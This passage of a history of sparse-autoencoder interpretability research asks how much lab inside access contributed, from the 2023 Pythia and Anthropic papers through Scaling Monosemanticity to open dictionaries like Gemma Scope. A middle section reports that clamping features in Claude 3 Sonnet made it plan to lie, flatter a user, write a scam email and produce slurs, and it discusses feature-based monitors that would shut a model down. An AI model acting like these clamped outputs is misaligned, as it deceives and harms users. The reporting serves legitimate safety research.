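The autumn 2023 papers are better described as the work of two teams following a published lead than as a multiple discovery in Merton's sense. Both teams started from *Toy Models of Superposition* and knew Conjecture's report, and members of each read the other's work before it was final. The earlier choice of a sparse autoencoder comes closer to a true multiple, since Conjecture and Anthropic seem to have made it separately. Even then, both were responding to *Toy Models*, which had recommended dictionary learning as one way out of superposition, and sparse autoencoders were already a known method of dictionary learning.

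Because both teams followed the same lead, their results are evidence that people in different circumstances could carry out the next step once someone had pointed to it. If the teams had had no common source, the results would have been evidence that the discovery was within reach of the field as a whole. The narrower conclusion is still useful for judging what inside access added, because the lead was public.

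The two results can count as independent evidence even if the teams shared ideas and the discoveries were not independent. The teams wrote their own code, trained their autoencoders differently and studied different parts of different models, so a programming error or a peculiarity of Pythia is unlikely to explain both results.

But both teams used the same collection of text, the same kind of sparsity penalty and variants of the same automated scoring, so the same weakness could affect both results. If the penalty produces combined features that the language model does not have, as Bricken and colleagues thought possible, both sets of dictionaries could contain them. Anthropic's test on a model with shuffled weights also showed that features can score well even when the model has learned nothing. The Pythia team did not run such a test, so agreement between the two sets of scores does not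 rule out this problem.

### The argument that outsiders did it too

The events of 2023 invite a simple argument about inside access:

1. The Pythia team got the same result as Anthropic's team.
2. The Pythia team had no inside access.
3. If a team gets a result without something, that thing is not necessary for the result.
4. So inside access was not necessary for the result.

Both teams' central finding was that a sparse autoencoder can split a language model's activations into features that are easier to interpret than neurons or other directions and that affect the model's output in sensible ways. They did not share every finding. The Pythia team had only mixed success on MLP layers, which Anthropic studied. It also had no counterpart to Anthropic's blind human ratings, its second model or its study of how features split in larger dictionaries. Anthropic had no equivalent of the Pythia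 team's comparisons with principal and independent components, or of its experiment swapping features between sentences. Anthropic also could not trace features through successive layers, because its model had only one.

The Pythia team had no access to unreleased weights or to a laboratory's computing and engineers. It may have gained some private knowledge from Jermyn's feedback and the advice from OpenAI. The safest claim is therefore that outsiders reached the central finding on open models with little or no inside access.

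One objection is that this still gives the outsiders too much credit, because Anthropic had posed the problem in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Conjecture's report opens with that paper's results, and without them there might have been no Pythia paper in 2023.

That is a good reason to credit Anthropic, but a weaker reason to think inside access was necessary. Anthropic published the paper, and outsiders could repeat its experiments without a laboratory's resources. Yun and colleagues had also applied dictionary learning to BERT a year before. Anthropic paid people to work on a basic question, which a university or charitable funder could also have done. If Anthropic had not published the paper, outsiders who relied on it would have depended on inside access.

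The details of the Pythia paper count against a second objection, that the outsiders succeeded partly because Anthropic's staff privately told them what worked. The teams were in contact, but Cunningham and colleagues did not restart dead features, mostly used tied weights, and trained on far less data than Anthropic's team. If they had known Anthropic's methods in any detail, they would surely have tried them. The essential parts of the method were also already in Conjecture's public report.

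Because of the contacts, it is wrong to call the two results independent in Merton's sense. It is unclear how much general encouragement or advice helped. It may be easier to persist with an uncertain method after learning that a well-funded laboratory is also pursuing it, and the Pythia team could have learned this from Hume's comment.

The unnamed senior researcher whose view appeared in the Long-Term Future Fund's report thought, roughly, that outsiders had a promising result but only Anthropic's paper was convincing. If so, it took a laboratory to establish the result. Anthropic's paper was more thorough on whether a typical feature is interpretable and on how much of a layer the features account for. Anthropic also published browsable displays of the features from 90 dictionaries, so readers could check whether the paper's examples were typical.

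Anthropic's evidence came from a one-layer model, and its paper cited the Pythia work as a reason to hope that the method would work on larger ones. The two papers' strengths were complementary. Nanda's replication suggests that the main parts of Anthropic's case did not need a laboratory, since he reproduced them on an open model with a single GPU, although he knew the methods and results before he started. Anthropic's extra evidence is better explained by the size of its team and the time it could spend than by anything only a laboratory could have.

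Finally, neither team studied a production model. Chris Olah, who gave general guidance on Anthropic's research, had argued in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that work with the largest models is necessary. If he was right, we can learn little about the research that matters most from what outsiders could do with small models in 2023. A result on Pythia-70M shows that people could discover the method without production weights, but not that the method works on Claude, which no outsider could have checked in 2023.

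### What each part of inside access added in 2023

Access to unreleased production weights added nothing to either paper's main results. Anthropic's researchers used Claude 2 only to write and test descriptions of features. Their unpublished work on somewhat larger models may be an exception, but readers could not assess it. The 2023 results don't show whether access to production weights matters, because Anthropic's researchers barely used it.

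Computing power helped, but less than the gap between 8 billion and 50 million activations suggests. Nanda trained on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours, with an autoencoder that had 16 times as many weights as the one Anthropic studied most closely. At that speed, training on 8 billion would take about two days on one workstation card. By the Pythia team's own figures, up to 50 million activations in under an hour, it would take less than a week. A team with donated computing could have managed a run of either length.

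Repeating the work many times would have been harder. Ninety two-day runs would occupy a single card for about six months, not counting failed runs or the larger dictionaries. Anthropic's team needed many runs because it had no single measure of success and had to compare settings by trial and error. Bricken and colleagues write that it is hard to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into adjusting the algorithms and settings. Templeton, Bricken and Tom Conerly also did the engineering for training on so many tokens, using infrastructure that others maintained. These resources probably explain much of the improvement on MLP layers, where the Pythia team had struggled. The central finding did not require them, since the Pythia team had reached it in the residual stream with far fewer.

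Anthropic's unpublished findings about larger datasets and restarting dead features could have improved the Pythia team's dictionaries. Knowing about Anthropic's failed attempts to train monosemantic models could have kept others from pursuing the same unproductive approach, which had begun to interest Conjecture's researchers. Anthropic had also found that standard dictionary learning methods overfit badly.

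Despite this knowledge, Anthropic did not publish first. Part of the reason may be that its researchers had spent time on several approaches, while the outsiders concentrated on the one in Conjecture's report. Anthropic's team also did more work before publishing, so the order of the papers is weak evidence of which team first had convincing results. The Pythia paper shows that outsiders could do without most of Anthropic's unpublished technical findings, but it doesn't rule out that private conversations with people at Anthropic and OpenAI helped them.

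## Features in Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published the first of these results that depended on unreleased weights. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the same version that customers used, after its training as an assistant. The project tested Anthropic's prediction, made seven months earlier, that the main obstacle to interpreting large models would be engineering rather than science.

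### From one layer to a production model

The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, whereas in 2023 it had used an MLP layer. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training autoencoders on it takes less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain its more abstract features. They also suspected that large models often compute parts of a single feature in different layers, which they called cross-layer superposition. The residual stream combines these parts, though at the halfway point it lacks any that later layers add.

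Hoagy Cunningham of the Pythia team, which had also favoured the residual stream, had since joined Anthropic. Templeton and colleagues credit Cunningham with the preliminary work showing that the residual stream would suit Sonnet.

The autoencoder itself changed little. The main difference was in the loss:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*c*₁‖**f**₁‖ + *c*₂‖**f**₂‖ + … + *c*ₕ‖**f**ₕ‖)

Here λ corresponds to α in the Pythia team's version. In 2023 both teams had fixed every feature direction at length 1 so that training could not reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. The new penalty multiplies each coefficient by the length of its direction, so the lengths can vary freely. A coefficient of 4 on a direction of length ½ incurs the same penalty as a coefficient of 2 on a direction of length 1. Trenton Bricken proposed the change, which Anthropic's April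 2024 research update described as probably the most important since the October paper.

The update lists several smaller changes. The team rescaled the activations so that a given λ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes, and raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. It also stopped restarting dead features, because fewer than 1% were dead at the end of training. Very large dictionaries trained with the 2023 procedure often had a higher loss, many dead features or many near-copies of the same feature.

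The team trained three dictionaries on Sonnet. The numbers of live features below follow from the dead shares.

| Features | Share dead | Live features, approximately | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The last column is an example of the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had seen in the one-layer model. Dead features had clearly returned at the largest sizes. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 12 times as many live ones. The team counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, so some dead features may only be very rare.

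In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Scaling laws for dictionaries

The compute needed to train an autoencoder on a given model is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The same amount of compute can train one million features for 200,000 steps or two million features for 100,000 steps. At Sonnet's scale, a bad choice of these numbers would have wasted a lot of compute.

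In the April update, Anthropic had described a way to choose an autoencoder's size and training time. The researchers trained many autoencoders of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. They found the combination with the lowest loss for each computing budget, then used the trend to predict the best combination for budgets too large to explore. Language model developers plan their training runs the same way, using trends known as scaling laws.

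On Sonnet, the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in the computing budget, so each doubling of the budget reduced the loss by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and training steps also followed power laws, and the number of features grew somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used these trends to set the training length of the largest dictionary and to narrow the range of learning rates they tried.

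This method finds the dictionary with the lowest loss, which may not be the most useful one. In some runs described in the April update, halving the number of features and doubling the training time changed both parts of the loss by less than 1%, but the number of active features fell by 30%. The team also tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved its numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and the team could not explain why. The researchers could use scaling laws to decide how to allocate compute, but they still had no direct measure of whether a dictionary was good.

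### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activates more weakly on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

The team gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every case, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The feature was therefore not just detecting particular words.

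To test how specific the feature was, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations. A score of 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the highlighted text, and 0 meant it was irrelevant to the whole passage. The strongest activations scored very well, and scores fell as activations weakened.

Robert Huben of the Pythia team objected to naming the feature after its strongest examples. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 June 2024 under the name Robert Aizi, Huben pointed out that most of the feature's activations are weak. By Anthropic's ratings, the typical text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Huben estimated from the plot that the name fits less than 10% of activations, and compared using that name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Burget (2024), in *Quick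 Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, reached a similar conclusion from the same plots.

A co-author of the Pythia paper replied that activation strength matters, because removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues had made a similar point and found that setting weak activations to zero improved specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. This is a fair defence of the name as a description of what the feature does when it matters most, but it does not help someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. Huben's example was a system that shuts a model down when a certain feature fires. A low threshold would cause constant false alarms, and a high one would miss real cases.

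The ratings also do not measure sensitivity, which is how often a feature fires when its subject is present. Huben suggested searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each instance. In July 2024, Anthropic tried a more general method and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out relevant passages from 160,000 short pieces of text. The bridge came up too rarely to provide enough examples. The team found that the names of the other features it tested did not describe them perfectly, and that several features might together represent one broad topic.

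### Holding a feature at a high value

The researchers tested the feature's effect by clamping it, which means holding its coefficient at a chosen value while the model runs. The Pythia team made the same kind of edit in its sentence-swapping experiment, but here the researchers edited a single feature and used the same value at every token.

When the team clamped the feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude altered in this way for 24 hours that week. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) posted one of its recipes, which included wiping the fog off the bridge before pouring melted chocolate over it.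 Anthropic stressed that it had changed only the model's activations, with no hidden instruction or extra training.

The demonstration is very strong evidence that the direction is related to the bridge. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because the model never reaches such values by itself. The team usually had to set features outside their normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features would normally be active too. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

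In an experiment from its April update, Anthropic used more ordinary feature strengths, switching features off or doubling them in the four-layer model. It compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of similar size. The feature directions had more influence than chance would explain, though the team called the results preliminary.

### A feature for errors in code

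Most of the features in the one-layer model concerned particular tokens or scripts. Sonnet had more abstract features, which the researchers showed most carefully with one from the smallest dictionary. This feature fired when a Python function contained the misspelled variable "rihgt".

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python code. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs, where nothing was misspelled. Anthropic's team concluded that the feature represented a wide range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

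Clamping the feature had the expected effects in both directions. At three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. When the prompt also ended with the symbol that invites a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, but this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

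A related feature fired on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When the researchers clamped it on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

Because Sonnet is a deep model, the team could also look for intermediate steps, which a one-layer model barely has. They gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off the active features one at a time. The five that contributed most to the answer, Sacramento, represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so a list of the most active features would have left it out. Templeton and colleagues admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. For some other sentences, the important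 features mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using the automated method from 2023, to see whether ordinary features were also interpretable. The features scored significantly higher. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, which they took to mean that the features were not simply copies of neurons. Huben thought 0.3 was surprisingly high, since a simulation with random data never reached 0.02. Both observations can be true, because a feature built from many neurons should be weakly correlated with some of them.

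### Deception, bias and dangerous content

The team also searched for features that might matter for safety. It found features for security flaws in code, racist language, flattery, secrecy, hiding one's strength until the right moment, and biological weapons. Clamping some of them changed Claude's behaviour:

| Feature | Strength, as a multiple of its maximum | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | wrote a program that copies text into too small a block of memory |
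| Awareness of gender bias in professions | 5 | assumed that a nurse was female, and commented on the stereotype |
| Flattery | 5 | called a user who claimed to have invented a common saying an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | wrote a request for $1,000,000 that it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

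In one case, clamping made the model more honest. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, it normally claims to have done so, although a transformer cannot forget a word in the middle of a conversation. A feature for inner conflict was active just before this answer. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

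Templeton and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading much into the existence of these features. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and wrote that a model trained on many stories about betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal. They said the features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that the more interesting question was when they activate. They also wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety in practice.

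"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives a similar warning about questions such as "How do you feel?", which activated features for ghosts, AI that threatens humanity, and people who insincerely say they are fine. Claude might use a feature for dangerous AI just to explain that it has been trained to be harmless, so the activations do not show that it has bad intentions or feelings.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thought the work had achieved less than it should have. Before the paper came out, Casper listed ten things it might do, and later judged in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that it had done three. Casper mainly objected that Anthropic showed chosen examples and did not compare features with ways of changing a model's behaviour that need fewer resources. One commenter replied that finding out whether the method worked on a large model was important in itself.

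In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues tested each of seven features against a direction made by subtracting the average activation on one or two unrelated texts from the average on one or two relevant ones. The direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases, and in the other five only the feature usefully changed the output. But such directions usually improve with more examples, and the team said that with enough examples they might match or beat the features. The comparison supports the claim that a dictionary is convenient once it has been trained, but not the stronger claim that it works best. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later described the May experiments as qualitative.

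### Finding a feature named in advance

All these examples began with features that the dictionaries happened to contain. Huben was more concerned about whether the method could find a feature that someone had named in advance, which would matter if safety depended on that particular feature.

Templeton and colleagues found evidence that even their largest dictionary lacked features for many things the model knew. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but that dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would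 need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Information about a rare concept can still be present when the concept has no feature of its own, because the model can represent it through a combination of common ones.

Huben also compared the safety-related features that Anthropic listed from the smallest and largest dictionaries. Only 7 of the 22 from the smallest had a counterpart on the list from the largest. Huben took this as a sign that the method does not consistently find the same features.

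A commenter replied that the lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that the largest dictionary contained at least some of the missing features. Huben agreed that this was plausible. Neither could check, because only Anthropic could search the full dictionaries. According to a comment under *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, another LessWrong post, the public catalogue showed 1,000 random features from each dictionary. A sample of that size is enough to judge a typical feature, but it is very unlikely to include a particular one among 34 million.

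The co-author who had defended the bridge feature's name suggested a practical remedy, training the autoencoder on plenty of text about the subject of interest. The outside researchers had trained an autoencoder only on chess data, and it had learned only chess features. This remedy could help with known concerns, but not with ones nobody has thought of.

### The weights, the computing and the engineers

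Huben observed that the autoencoder was almost identical to those both teams had used eight months earlier. It had none of the refinements other researchers had proposed since. The main difference was width. Bricken and colleagues had concentrated on dictionaries with 8 features per neuron, and the Pythia team had mostly used 2 per dimension. Huben estimated that even Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Sonnet had at least 30 per dimension. Burget likewise saw mostly existing techniques on a larger scale. Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, agreed in a comment but thought scale had been the point. He compared the task to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive for individual laboratories.

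Working at this scale required a lot of engineering. *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers, describes the mathematics as relatively simple and the move from one graphics processor to many as the real challenge. Adly Templeton wrote the code that split an autoencoder across several processors. Others found ways to collect and shuffle far more activations, coordinate many dependent computing jobs, and display millions of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, who thank the teams that trained Sonnet and ran Anthropic's computing cluster.

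Few other employers could have assigned so many people to the problem. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, had perhaps 50 full-time jobs. Its own team held 17 of them, after hiring 10 people in 2023.

Every claim about Claude itself required access to its weights. Neel Nanda had replicated the one-layer result, but outsiders could not replicate this work because Anthropic kept the weights private. Anthropic also withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots.

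Researchers did not need Claude to show that sparse autoencoders produce abstract and usable features in a large model. Anthropic has not said how large Sonnet is, so any comparison is a guess. Huben assumed an upper limit of a trillion parameters, while a commenter thought Sonnet was closer to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose weights Meta had already released. If the commenter was right, outsiders could have used a model of similar size to test features across languages, features for errors in code, clamping and the scaling laws. Claude 3 Opus, which rated the features, was available to paying customers. Testing features on photographs would have required an open model that accepts images.

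But open weights would not have made the work cheap. Llama's residual stream has about 8,200 dimensions. For each feature, an autoencoder needs two weights per dimension, one to detect the feature and one to reconstruct the activation, so a dictionary of one million features would have about 17 billion weights. One of 34 million would have about 550 billion, nearly eight times as many as the language model. One commenter on *EIS XIII* wrote that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not the scaling experiment. For a well-funded outside group, scaling was a question of money and staff. Goodfire later collected 3 billion activations overnight from an open model with a trillion parameters, according to its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

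Even with Anthropic's resources, Templeton and colleagues found only some of the features in one layer of Sonnet. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model, and that finding them in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing than training Sonnet had.

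## The same methods on open models since 2024

In August 2024, less than three months after Anthropic published its features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Google DeepMind released sparse autoencoders with a million features each for two open models. Both models were probably much smaller than Sonnet, and none of the main public collections has come near the 34 million features of Anthropic's largest dictionary. How quickly open models caught up therefore depends on whether work at this smaller scale counts as a match and whether DeepMind, itself a frontier laboratory, counts as an outsider.

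### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

The quickest match came from OpenAI, another closed laboratory. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. They used 40 billion tokens and took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary was twice as wide but had about 12 million live features.

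The researchers kept features from dying with two changes. They initialized each feature with the same encoder and decoder direction, though the two could diverge during training. They also added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

GPT-4 still predicted text considerably worse when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced its original activations. The dictionary scored 98.2% on Bricken and colleagues' measure of the share of loss recovered, but Gao and colleagues thought this figure overstated its quality, because the measure's baseline, setting the residual stream to zero, severely damages a model. By their own measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also found that many of the features' activations,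 especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

In their scaling results for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary fully grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features. Compute is proportional to features multiplied by tokens, so it grows as *n*^1.65, and a dictionary with 16 times as many features needs about 100 times as much compute. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Measurements on small open models therefore underestimate the compute needed for production models.

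OpenAI released its code, dictionaries for the small open model GPT-2, and a website for browsing features from GPT-2 and GPT-4. It did not release the GPT-4 dictionary, which would have been little use to anyone who could not record GPT-4's activations. OpenAI's result made it less likely that Anthropic's success was specific to Claude, but outsiders could not check either company's result.

OpenAI's team thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for feedback on an earlier version of its paper, and several of his colleagues and three of the Pythia paper's authors for discussions.

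### Dictionaries that anyone can download

Joseph Bloom had already released dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2's residual stream when DeepMind released a much larger set in August 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Later that year, a team at Fudan University released Llama Scope, which extracted millions of features from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection that DeepMind released for Gemma 3. The newest large collection is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the open Qwen models.

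| Date | Released by | Language models | Public dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Joseph Bloom | GPT-2 small | residual stream, every layer |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 small | a full set, with training code |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | over 2,000, with about 16,000 to 1 million features each |
| Late 2024 | Fudan University team | Llama 3.1 8B | millions of features in total |
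| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3: five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat | every layer, with about 16,000 to 1 million features each |
| May 2026 | Qwen Team | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | every layer, with about 32,000 to 128,000 features each |

The interpretability company Goodfire has also released dictionaries for two larger open models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1.

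The models' own developers made four of these collections: OpenAI's for GPT-2, the two for Gemma and the one for Qwen. Outsiders can use the results freely, but they could not have made the Gemma and Qwen dictionaries in quite the same way, because the text used to train them was not released with the model weights. DeepMind trained the Gemma 2 dictionaries on text like that used to train the first Gemma models, and the Qwen team used its own in-house training text. An outside team would have to use other text, and its dictionaries might differ because concepts that are common in the text are more likely to get a feature. Pythia's training text is public, so outsiders can train dictionaries for it on the same text as the model.

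The Gemma collections also required a great deal of computing. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes and training more than a trillion parameters for the second collection. Lieberum and colleagues said they published the dictionaries because cost limited what researchers outside industry could do.

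A single dictionary takes much less compute to train. On eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips, one training step for a dictionary of about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds and covered 4,096 activations. At that rate, training on eight billion activations takes about 1.95 million steps, or roughly a day. The stored activations for one location in the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes, but a team that trained only one or two dictionaries could generate them during training instead. The full project took so much compute because it repeated the training across layers, locations, widths and levels of sparsity.

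DeepMind depended on outsiders for some of the tools used to load and demonstrate its dictionaries. Google's download page, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives instructions for loading the dictionaries with SAELens, a software library hosted on Bloom's GitHub account. McDougall and colleagues thank Bloom and two others for supporting the demonstrations on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

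### Shrinkage

Researchers also changed the autoencoder itself. Much of this work began with the flaw that Sharkey had acknowledged in Conjecture's method: the sparsity penalty makes features look weaker than they are, so that a strength of 2 comes out as 1.5. In general, for a true strength *a* and a penalty α, the loss is

(*a* − *x*)² + α*x*

which is lowest at *x* = *a* − α/2, or at zero if *a* is less than α/2. With α = 1, every estimate is half a unit too low. A feature with strength 10 loses only 5%, but one with strength 1 loses half. Researchers call this shrinkage, or feature suppression.

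Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, linked shrinkage to the poor reconstructions in the Pythia paper. They did the work in MATS, the training programme that had also supported the Pythia paper. Gao and colleagues describe their remedy as adjusting one scaling factor per feature after training. This can only partly fix the shrinkage in the simple example above, because a feature that appears at strengths 1 and 10 would shrink to 0.5 and 9.5, and no single factor restores both.

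At DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their gated autoencoder separates detecting which features are present from estimating how strong they are, so the penalty that discourages features from switching on need not weaken the ones that do. They reported better reconstructions than the usual method at the same sparsity.

### Counting features instead of adding up their strengths

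The Gemma dictionaries use a simpler design, also from DeepMind, called JumpReLU. Each feature has its own learned threshold θ. If the encoder's measurement is above θ, it passes through unchanged, and otherwise it becomes zero. The penalty depends only on how many features are active:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active features)

With λ = 1 and one feature of strength 2, leaving the feature off gives a loss of 4. Switching it on at full strength gives a loss of 1, and any other nonzero strength would add error. The best estimate is therefore 2, with no shrinkage. At a true strength of 0.5, the loss is 0.25 with the feature off and 1 with it on, so leaving it off is better.

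This loss is hard to train with because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features the same, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. DeepMind's researchers approximated that signal using measurements very close to the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues describe JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives.

Gao and colleagues trace the basic function to work on autoencoders from 2014 and to a 2019 paper on defending networks against attacks, which called it JumpReLU. Glen Taggart proposed it for sparse autoencoders in 2024, under the name ProLU, before DeepMind published its version.

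Gao and colleagues at OpenAI solved this with TopK, which they took from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach it.

To check that TopK removed shrinkage, Gao and colleagues fixed which features were active on each token and then searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in the older autoencoders, as expected if training had pushed them too low, but not in the TopK ones. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two designs, so TopK must have had other advantages.

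TopK autoencoders may remove many weak, misleading activations. Gao and colleagues used an automated method to describe features as short patterns of tokens, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions identified a share of real activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ordinary ones, with only slightly more false alarms. TopK also had the best overall results in their comparison with the standard, gated and ProLU designs, though the gated autoencoder came close on reconstruction.

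TopK gives every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the token is, which its authors acknowledged as a weakness. In December 2024, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch. With an average of 32 features per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 largest coefficients wherever they occur, so some tokens can have 50 features and others 10. Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's one-layer result in 2023, was by then at DeepMind.

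### Nested dictionaries

Feature absorption is another problem, and a more accurate count of active features does not remove it. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for cities and another for Paris. Both should be active on the word "Paris". But the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the city direction to the Paris feature. The city feature then stops responding to Paris, so someone using it to search for cities would miss one of the best-known examples.

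Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nanda and two others described in March 2025, discourage this by training dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The loss adds up several reconstruction errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* features, where *m* takes values such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. Suppose the smallest group includes the city feature but not the Paris feature. If the city feature doesn't fire on "Paris", that group reconstructs "Paris" less accurately and the loss rises. General features therefore tend to be among the first features and to keep firing on specific cases.

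Google DeepMind used a version of this loss for its Gemma 3 dictionaries. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team, cites evidence that the loss reduces absorption, and DeepMind says it helped find more useful concepts and fixed certain flaws in the first collection. The team also changed JumpReLU training by setting a target for the number of active features and penalising the squared distance from it, and by adding a penalty on features that fire very often. A strong version of the second penalty eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

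Staff at DeepMind and OpenAI produced most of these designs, with important contributions from people outside both companies. The designs did not depend on access to a production model. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with its alternatives on GPT-2, which anyone can download, as well as on GPT-4. The laboratories' advantages were time, computing power and several researchers working on the same problem.

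The improvements also spread quickly once they were public. The Qwen team used TopK and OpenAI's method for preventing dead features, and reported a negligible number of dead features in almost all its dictionaries. It followed an outside team in discarding extremely large activations, which often occurred at the first token of a text. McDougall and colleagues adapted code by Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-70M with about 200 million activations in each of eight runs. The original Pythia team had used at most 50 million per dictionary.

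### Following features through a whole model

Anthropic's three dictionaries for Sonnet came from one point halfway through the model. Following a computation from start to finish requires dictionaries at many points, and public work was ahead in this respect by August 2024.

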